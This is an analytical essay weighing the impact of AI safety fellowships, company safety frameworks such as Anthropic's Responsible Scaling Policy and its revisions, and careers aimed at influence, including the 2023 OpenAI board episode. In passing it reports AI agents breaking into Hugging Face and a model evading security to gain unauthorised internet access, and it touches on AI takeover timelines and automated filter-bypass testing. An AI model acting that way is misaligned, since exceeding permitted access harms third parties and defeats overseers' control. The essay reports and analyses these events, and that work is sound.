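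So the 10% in the first calculation is at the top of the assessors' range for this programme, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every other programme. The camp is short and now online, and some of the eight people may have changed direction for unrelated reasons. A residential programme that pays people for months could have a much larger effect on each participant, or it could select people so accomplished that they hardly needed the programme.

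Most programmes have published less than this. The 2026 audit covered 17 of them. Funders had spent at least $70 million on these and similar programmes. None of the 17 had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims, and one gave its full cost per outcome. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or saying how it got the number. AI Safety Camp, one of the programmes with the least money, was the only one to publish a full outside assessment. One of MATS's leaders suggested this was because well-funded programmes don't need one to persuade donors. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never released the results.

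*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* pools 647 profiles from nine fellowships and estimates that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. Its author, Christopher Clay, warns that he judged this quickly and by eye, and that the profiles include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. He calls the share who would have entered the field without a fellowship the "Golden Egg" and asks for help finding a way to estimate it. Several people who run fellowships told him they badly want to know this too.

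### Comparing people around the cutoff

The auditor proposed estimating a programme's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below its admission cutoff, a method called *regression discontinuity design*. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. People who score 81 and 79 are probably much alike, but only the first group gets in. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second work full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the 15-point gap is a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect on people near the cutoff. This requires no experiment, because programmes already have the scores and can find most people's later jobs online, though they would have to deal with privacy and consent.

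The comparison needs about 170 people on each side of the line to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 45% at the usual level of statistical significance. Most cohorts have between 12 and 120 people, so the auditor recommended combining several programmes.

Data from MATS give some support to the idea that people near the admission cutoff are similar. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application information explains 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants, depending on the cohort. It calls fine-grained ranking among the top fifth "largely guesswork". The data include only people who took part, so applications look less informative than they would across the whole pool, but the relevant comparison here is among people near the top.

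A clearer problem with the proposal is that MATS doesn't really have a cutoff where one would be useful. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer cohort that year. It advanced roughly the top 600 by score to a final stage, where individual mentors ranked the people they wanted. Applicants just above the score cutoff had almost no chance of an offer, so comparing them with those just below would show nothing. The useful comparison is between the 120 or so applicants who got offers and the 63 on the waiting list, but mentors separated those groups using their own judgement. Comparing them would still be far better than having no comparison group.

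Rejected applicants also try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of that cohort's applicants said they had applied before. Others presumably go to a different fellowship. Suppose a programme raises the chance of working in AI safety from 50% to 70%, and 40% of the people it narrowly rejects attend something equally good. Then 58% of those narrowly rejected will work in AI safety, and the programme will seem to add 12 points instead of 20. The 12-point estimate is right for a funder deciding whether this one programme should exist, given all the others, but much too low for a funder deciding whether anybody should run such programmes.

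### Three replies from the programmes

MATS's co-leader gave several reasons for not running a randomised trial. Powerful AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters. The programme's best mentors are volunteers who want to work with the strongest applicants, and they might leave if applicants were chosen by lottery. Its most important results, such as new organisations, take six to 18 months to appear. These are decent objections to a lottery, but the auditor had suggested looking up people whom programmes had already accepted or rejected, which would take none of the mentors' time. If anything, urgency makes it more important to learn quickly if a programme isn't working.

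Others doubted that people near the cutoff matter most. A commenter who had worked on selection for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, said the courses are mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth doesn't measure the effect on those three. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

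Both could be right. Suppose each of the top three will produce ten units of work if they enter the field, and each of the others one. If the course causes 10% of the top three and 30% of the rest to enter, it gains three units from the top three and 3.6 from the rest. If it causes 20% of the top three to enter, it gains six units from them. Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo would not exist without MATS suggests that programmes do have this effect on very able people, but it is one case. The cutoff comparison is best suited to deciding whether a programme should grow from 60 places to 70. Deciding whether it should exist also requires examining the careers of its most successful graduates one by one and asking what else they were about to do.

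The third reply is that programmes also help people who would have entered anyway to start sooner. MATS's co-leader said its main goal was to speed people up. In the first calculation, three people entered because of the programme. If 12 others would have entered anyway but start six months earlier because of it, they add $12 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 2.1$ years of research, with the same discounts for replaceable posts and lower ability. The total rises from 3.15 to 5.25 years, which is more than the four staff years that the programme used.

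This is the best of the three replies, since it can turn a loss into a gain on modest assumptions. The evidence for it is still thin. In MATS's 2024 survey, 14% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six, but these answers concern publications rather than careers. Programmes could compare how long accepted and narrowly rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field. The auditor thought this measure might make it easier to compare applicants around the cutoff, because anyone can observe when a person starts a job. ML4Good has since published its own assessment and intends to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

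### Which people are scarce

Even if we knew $e$ exactly, we would still need to estimate $f$, the share of posts that nobody as good would have filled. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on it. $f$ depends on whether the field is short of people or of jobs, and for junior researchers it looks increasingly short of jobs, with over 2,000 fellows due to finish in 2026. If an employer has ten good candidates for a post, the second-best will usually be almost as useful as the best. If $f$ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, even the successful programme in the first calculation, with an entry share of 0.3, adds only 1.9 years of research for its four staff years.

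By MATS's count, a tenth of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations, which create jobs for other people. This is a good reason to judge a programme by more than its placement rate. It also suggests that the field would benefit more from additional founders than from another hundred applicants for the same fellowship.

Senior researchers are harder to find. MATS matches about 120 participants with about 100 mentors, and in its first alumni survey 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The less useful mentors mostly had little time or little experience of mentoring. A programme that recruits more beginners without more mentors will therefore tend to lower $a$. An experienced research manager who supervises six newcomers and raises each one's output from 0.4 to 0.7 of a full researcher's would add the equivalent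 of 1.8 full researchers without recruiting anyone.

The most striking claims concern grantmakers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts philanthropic spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned more than $1 billion for 2026. In a recruitment post, Coefficient Giving said that a new grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year. If it hired one fewer, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". It often ends a hiring round with fewer people than it wanted, so a good candidate who declines may leave the post empty. (80,000 Hours, which recommends the career, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.)

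A commenter on the recruitment post found this hard to believe. He said he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and that another fund hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions after a month or two of investigation. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the post, replied that some of these organisations were trying to find other donors, some could use more money but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, and others were waiting for someone to have time to evaluate them. He said most of the new staff would spend their time working out what was missing from the field and finding people to start it, which takes far longer than approving applications.

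The reply is plausible, but it changes the calculation. If money sits for a year and somebody then spends it equally well, the grantmaker's contribution is the value of spending it a year earlier. At a 20% annual discount rate, moving $30 million forward by a year is worth $6 million of extra grants today, not $30 million. That would still pay for 75 years of research at $80,000 a year, roughly the AI Safety Camp assessors' estimate of the cost of funding a researcher. The value could be lower, because the marginal grants may be worse than average, or higher, because a growing queue may delay the money for much longer than a year. Some opportunities also disappear if funding is delayed. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers leaving a major AI company who had other job offers and might never have started their organisation if the grant had come later.

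Even a tenth of the estimate compares well with a typical course. This doesn't mean that a typical course graduate should become a grantmaker. Muehlhauser said that generalist roles often suit recent graduates, but that the team can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. A reader pointed out that the recent graduates he named had all been to Harvard or Oxford. Funders are short of people they will trust with tens of millions of dollars, and another introductory course won't produce many.

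Leaders in the field mostly agree that it lacks people more than money, a common theme in the memos attendees wrote for the 2026 summit. But when the organisers asked them which areas most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. The attendees may be wrong about this, since they came largely from one part of the field, as one critic complained. Still, the field's greatest need is unlikely to be more technical researchers, since most of the large fellowships already train them.

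Nobody has tested these impressions properly, though it wouldn't be very hard. Employers know how long each vacancy stayed open, whether they had to advertise it again, and whom they would have hired if their first choice had said no.

### Training people for work that AI may do

The remaining input is $y$, the number of useful years a new researcher has ahead. It depends on what AI systems will be able to do by the time the researcher finishes training, and they already do some safety research very well.

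In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the researchers earned $150.

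The contest was unequal because the people had no chance to test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Some of the agents' advantage must be luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A second experiment is more worrying for anyone who runs a course. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no noticeable difference.

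All of this was done on problems with good automatic tests, which much of safety research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks are hard to supervise, so AI-produced research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Someone therefore has to decide which results to trust. Baig and colleagues tested models on choosing between safety proposals and found that Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, well below the 77% they estimated for people.

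*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests the same about research in general. It compares over 90,000 proposals by six models, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models were good at identifying the topics researchers would work on, but seldom proposed the same concrete approaches. Matching what researchers do is a questionable test of taste, since they may be wrong. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success, and rated the ideas that matched no human paper lowest.

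So a newcomer who learns to improve scores on existing tests may be useful for only a few years, while one who can design a good test or spot the flaw in a persuasive result may be useful for longer. Chen and colleagues imagine a similar division of labor, in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Someone who does the human part well could direct far more research than they could do alone, which would raise the value of training them.

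However, the judgement in Baig and colleagues' test came from experienced researchers. People have usually acquired such judgement by spending years on the kind of work that agents now do for $4 an hour. If each graduate has one useful discounted year instead of three, the programme gains 3.15 years of research instead of 9.45, and again loses almost a year overall. A course for mid-career scientists, who can already tell a sound experiment from a bad one, would be less affected than a course for undergraduates.

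## Whether norm-setting changes what companies and governments do

Norm-setting doesn't require new recruits, and when it works it can affect a whole industry at once. For a new norm to reduce risk, one company has to adopt a practice and others have to copy it. Lawmakers may then have to impose it on companies that don't adopt it voluntarily, and companies have to keep following it when it becomes expensive. We can look for evidence that each step happened and that the earlier steps caused the later ones.

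Karnofsky gave a version of this argument in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks a leading AI company can develop safety measures so cheap that its rivals will adopt them, and can try out rules that governments might later impose on everyone. The measures have to be cheap because, in his view, many people in the industry don't believe in the risks and have no wish to slow down. (Karnofsky isn't a neutral observer. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.)

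In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how pressure might reach those rivals. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This is believable because AI companies compete hard for researchers. But we have only his word for it, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

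Suppose five companies each cause a fifth of the total risk, and a new safeguard removes a tenth of the risk from any company that uses it. The first company to adopt it reduces the total by 2%. If its example makes each of the other four 25 percentage points more likely to adopt the safeguard, the expected reduction from copying is

$$4 \times 0.25 \times 2\% = 2\%,$$

which is as much as the direct effect. But if all four would have adopted the safeguard anyway, the example achieved nothing. We therefore can't measure a norm-setter's impact by counting the companies that followed.

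### How safety frameworks spread

Company safety frameworks are a good case for tracing these steps. In a framework, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments to publish such frameworks. By early 2026, GovAI counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted one.

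Anthropic treats this as a success for its race to the top, and the order of events is consistent with that. But the other companies had other reasons to act. Karnofsky recalls working on the idea in 2023 with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They saw that AI companies wanted to look responsible, and tried to design something the companies might accept. If METR was promoting the same idea to several companies, those companies could have written similar documents without copying one another. After the Seoul summit, companies that published a framework were also keeping a promise to governments.

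This matters to anyone choosing where to work. If METR deserves most of the credit, then a small non-profit can set norms without building powerful AI, and one of the main arguments for joining a leading AI company is weaker. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the idea seriously only after a competitor had adopted it, then Anthropic did something METR couldn't have done alone. METR and Anthropic probably both contributed. GovAI says many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which suggests Anthropic at least influenced what they wrote.

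Practices that only Anthropic has adopted would give a clearer test of its influence. In February 2026 it promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including its reasons for going ahead with them. According to GovAI, no other leading developer was explaining such decisions in a structured way. If several rivals start doing so before any law requires it, they will probably have got the idea from Anthropic.

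The newer practice of embedding outside evaluators in AI companies seems to have spread within weeks. In autumn 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this. Amodei says a White House accord that September recommended similar steps. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would begin evaluating its safeguards from inside the company.

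That is what a race to the top should look like. But in July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company needed to reassure people regardless of what Anthropic did.

### What lawmakers copied

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's code of practice, also from 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It also calls for a safety framework from developers of the most powerful models.

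There is fairly good evidence that voluntary frameworks influenced these laws. Karnofsky says most of the regulation that has passed or looks likely to pass borrows heavily from the frameworks' practices and language, and GovAI calls the frameworks a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. A legislature also seems unlikely to order companies to publish a kind of document that nobody had written before.

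However, lawmakers copied the form of the frameworks more than their standards. Under SB 53, a developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The law could even encourage companies to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking the promises they make. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework, so it isn't clear that a California court could enforce the promises in its better-known policy.

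Voluntary frameworks may also have led to weaker laws by giving legislators a model to copy. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. The frameworks may have given legislators something that could pass after that defeat, or given opponents of strict regulation a mild alternative to support. We can't know how the debate would have gone without them. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", although they had felt like all that was possible.

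Anthropic's influence on the next round of laws is disputed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a leaked federal bill that the company had drafted. He thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

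The main federal result so far is the September accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." For now, the companies can ignore the accord without breaking any law. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding. If it does, this will be a second case of voluntary practice becoming law.

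### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. These are the main changes along the way:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months of improvements to a model can build up before a full reassessment, instead of three; wider escape clause | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
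| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Implied promise to pause dropped; defence against theft by governments becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
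| 3.2, April 2026 | None | A trust that helps oversee the company can request outside reviews |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The full risk reports must go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report |

Anthropic's promise to pause attracted the most attention. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. Karnofsky says he and METR never meant such policies to commit a company to pausing unilaterally. Still, GovAI thinks Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct people who thought it was.

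The promise always had an escape clause, which became wider. At first, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if another developer was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the third version, Anthropic instead starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

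The current policy applies these conditions to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic will delay such a model if necessary when it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with similar models have contained the risk of catastrophe, so a single careless competitor releases it from this promise. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four do is $0.8^4$, or 41%. Anthropic also expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether they meet the standard.

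Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI largely accepts this, and adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced an expensive pause. But a pause would also have been a credible warning, and GovAI doubts that a report of unacceptable risks would get the same reaction if the company kept working. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly break a promise later.

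Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already using, which it had been able to introduce on its own without too much burden, and gave up promises that would have been far more burdensome. Karnofsky would predict this, since he thinks commitments work best when they are difficult but achievable. So would a sceptic who thinks companies follow safety norms only while doing so is easy.

Karnofsky also favours vaguer commitments, because the field changes quickly and staff will still ask whether the company is keeping to the spirit of its commitments. Vague commitments may work inside a company, but outsiders can rarely prove that the company has broken them.

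Precise thresholds had problems too. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, and it couldn't show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

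### When safety becomes expensive

Karnofsky gives one good example of a policy changing what a company spent. Immediately after Anthropic adopted its first policy, its security team said it couldn't comply without more staff, and the team got the extra staff. This is better evidence than a general increase in safety spending because it connects the expense to a particular promise.

Other cases are less clear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter set of safeguards for the first time. That same month it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the security standard had to cover. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from outsiders getting around its safeguards. This may well be correct, but the timing makes it harder to say that Anthropic met its original standard.

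OpenAI's framework faced a similar test in 2026. That August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said that its new model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had and said it needed stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model the company had put in that category. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

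That is a substantial cost, and OpenAI accepted it while applying a framework it had published nearly three years earlier. But the framework's influence is hard to measure, because the break-in at Hugging Face had just happened and a company in that position would probably have added more monitoring without any framework. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for applying it in July, which OpenAI denied.

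Both companies have since delayed training. OpenAI did so in September 2026, after one of its models got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company could extend the delay and was moving more than 100 people from building models to work such as alignment and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

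Anthropic's delay is the sort of conduct that supporters of its original policy wanted, but it came nine months after the company had dropped its promise to pause. An April revision had clarified that Anthropic might still pause in cases its policy didn't cover, but didn't oblige it to. So the delay isn't evidence that written commitments bind a company. Anthropic's leaders may have been worried or responding to critics. Earlier that month, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Delaying may also have been easier after OpenAI had done so.

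How much the delay cost is also unclear. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors evidently weren't alarmed. That fits Amodei's view that responsible conduct can pay, but it also makes the delay a weaker test of whether the company would make a real sacrifice. (Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had been spreading that weekend, so the shares may have risen for other reasons.)

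Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days. The shorter wait is consistent with his belief that the whole industry has to slow down together, but it also shows how far a company's practice can be from the norm it recommends.

Outside checks on whether companies keep their promises are still limited. Anthropic's policy requires an independent review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they made anything safer. Anthropic assesses its own progress on its public safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed one in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways past its filters on biological weapons and comparing it with the results of its public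 bug bounties. Meeting a hard target early is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. This is what GovAI means when it says the company is grading its own homework. The evaluators now working inside AI companies could provide better evidence if the companies let them publish unfavourable findings.

### A form for research papers

Hendrycks tried to set a norm for individual researchers by promoting X-Risk Sheets. In the discussion under Scholl's essay, he said that filling one in would also make researchers collect evidence that they weren't just making AI more capable. His group had begun including the sheets in its papers. The norm would reduce risk only if other groups adopted the sheets too, and some of them changed or abandoned a project as a result.

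Bird Concept, who had compared the sheets to safety forms that students fill in at the last minute, thought widespread use could do harm. Researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helped, which would increase safetywashing. TW123 agreed that people would exploit the forms, and proposed requiring them only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek safety funding, with reviewers challenging weak answers. TW123 conceded that the sheets would not help funders who only checked that an applicant had filled one in.

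This makes the sheets only as useful as the people who read them, and experienced researchers often disagree about which safety proposals are better. A funder could test the idea cheaply by asking a random half of its applicants to complete a sheet. If these applicants withdrew or revised more of their proposals than the other half, or if reviewers caught more of the weak ones, the form would be having an effect. If the form only added a page of claims about safety, Bird Concept would have been right.

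Safety frameworks could become a formality in the same way. SB 53 can force a company to publish a framework, but it can't make the company's engineers change a launch decision because of it.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

Norm-setting can also have unintended effects. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

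People had spent years trying to persuade AI executives to say openly that development should slow down. Some probably worried that advocacy would make AI safety a partisan issue, but few can have expected customers to sue over it. The suit may well fail, because American antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and rivals don't make one by independently reaching the same opinion.

Even so, the suit exposes a legal difficulty in spreading a norm of caution. A company that fears losing its lead can slow down much more easily if it expects its competitors to do the same. Anthropic's promise to delay its most capable models when all its competitors have strong safeguards is meant to encourage this. A plaintiff could describe that promise as an offer to hold back products together, although the suit was reported as a complaint about public statements.

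The suit hasn't stopped the companies' leaders from speaking publicly. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The suit might still make company lawyers wary of private meetings where rivals compare safeguards in detail, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if such meetings stopped. But the threat of further suits gives companies a reason to ask for legislation, since they wouldn't need an agreement with one another if a law required them to slow down.

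## Whether taking a position of influence pays off

People who choose a job for career positioning hope to one day draft the laws that AI companies ask for, or to decide inside a company how to obey them. MathiasKB, commenting on Scholl's essay, called this "getting myself to a place of influence".

The plan works only if the person gets the later post while important decisions are still open, the post gives them real power over those decisions, and they still want what they wanted at the start. For example, an official who takes over AI policy a year after the main law has passed is too late to shape it, however senior the post.

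Suppose a trainee has a 30% chance of reaching a senior post, the post has a 50% chance of carrying real power, and the trainee has an 80% chance of keeping their original aims. If the important decisions were certain not to be made before the trainee reached the post, the plan would have a 12% chance of working, which is quite good for a chance to shape how a government handles AI. But the 12% figure assumes that the three chances are independent. If organisations prefer to promote people who have stopped causing trouble, the people who reach senior posts will often have changed their aims.

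### How long one can afford to prepare

The decisions may not wait. Suppose each year brings a 25% chance that somebody makes the decisive choices about advanced AI, perhaps by training a system that nobody can later correct. The chance that those choices are still open after five years of preparation is

$$0.75^5 \approx 0.24,$$

so the trainee's 12% falls to less than 3%. Two years of preparation leave 56% of the original chance, and one year leaves 75%.

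Long preparation can still be worthwhile. To justify the wait, a post that takes five years to reach has to offer about 4.2 times as much influence as one available today, or 14 times as much if the person has only a 30% chance of getting it. The head of a government department may well have more than 14 times the influence of a trainee. The calculation is mainly a reason not to spend years pursuing a modest promotion.

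Recent forecasts suggest that 25% a year may be too low. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group expects that in 2027 a company will probably be able to build AI researchers so good that it would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the decisive choices are over once AI reaches that level, someone who started preparing when the forecast came out and needed about 14 months would have a 35–65% chance of being ready in time. If the risk continued at the same rate, someone who needed five years would have a 1–16% chance.

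The chance that the decisive choices are still ahead probably wouldn't keep falling at the same rate, though. If 2028 arrives without such AI, that will be evidence that progress is slower than the forecasters thought. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a fast world, where the decisive choices have a 60% chance of happening each year, or a slow one, where they have a 5% chance. The average for the first year is 32.5%. If that rate stayed constant, the chance that the choices were still ahead after five years would be only 14%. With two possible worlds it is 39%, and nearly all of that comes from the slow one. Someone who prepares for five years is therefore relying on the world being slow, and should choose a post that would matter if it is.

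The forecasts have changed quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group changed its forecasts again in November, and its biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up due to AI alone at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. A forecast that can move so far on one report could also move back, especially as METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up at Anthropic as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

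Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, while the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Two years of preparation would be too long on Christiano's view but might be fine on Patel's.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Many people who want influential posts are trying to bring about such a slowdown. If the people already in those posts succeed, the decisions will stay open longer, and careers that take longer to build will become worthwhile again.

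### Posts that are useful from the first day

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to take a job that reduces risk now and might also lead to a better one. Suppose job A does one unit of direct good each year and gives a 10% chance of a senior post after five years. Job B does no direct good but gives a 20% chance of the same post. If the decisions were certain to stay open, the senior post would have to be worth more than 50 units for job B to be better. With a 25% chance each year that the decisions are settled, it would have to be worth more than about 130 units, even if direct work also stops counting after they are settled.

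Such jobs have become easier to find. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky listed 39 projects he was excited to see happening. They include training deceptive models to study how to detect deception, preventing people from building secret loyalties into a model, and deciding a company's policy on relationships between people and AI. He said people working on most such problems will know whether they have solved them, which was rarely true a few years earlier. The field also needs lawyers, security specialists and people who can run an organisation.

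The interview's career advice is to choose by personal fit when estimates of impact are noisy. This also makes sense for people seeking positions of influence, since they are more likely to get promoted at work they are good at. It's less helpful to someone who would fit equally well at an AI company and a regulator, because one job could do good while the other does harm.

Policy fellowships can shorten the preparation. They typically place someone in a legislature, government department or think tank for a limited period, and a fellow who arrives while a bill is under negotiation may be useful at once. But a programme would have to follow its fellows for years to show that fellowships lead to influence. MathiasKB's account of the European Parliament is one trainee's impression. An enthusiastic alumnus's story about improving a clause would be too, although it would be easier to check if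 the drafts survive. The auditor's cutoff comparison could show whether a fellowship gets people into government, but showing that they changed anything there would be much harder.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

The best-known attempt to gain influence over an AI company began in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years and Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. The money mattered less, since OpenAI's founding backers had already announced pledges of $1 billion.

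On paper, the seat was powerful. OpenAI was a non-profit whose board could appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the board kept control when OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. A director couldn't do much alone, but could see the company's plans, question its executives and vote. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year.

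On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire Altman. One of the four directors, the scientist Ilya Sutskever, also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the decision. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

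Open Philanthropy had obtained its board seat, important decisions had yet to be made, and the directors were willing to use their legal power. But the employees could take their skills elsewhere, and Microsoft was ready to pay them, so the board couldn't enforce its decision.

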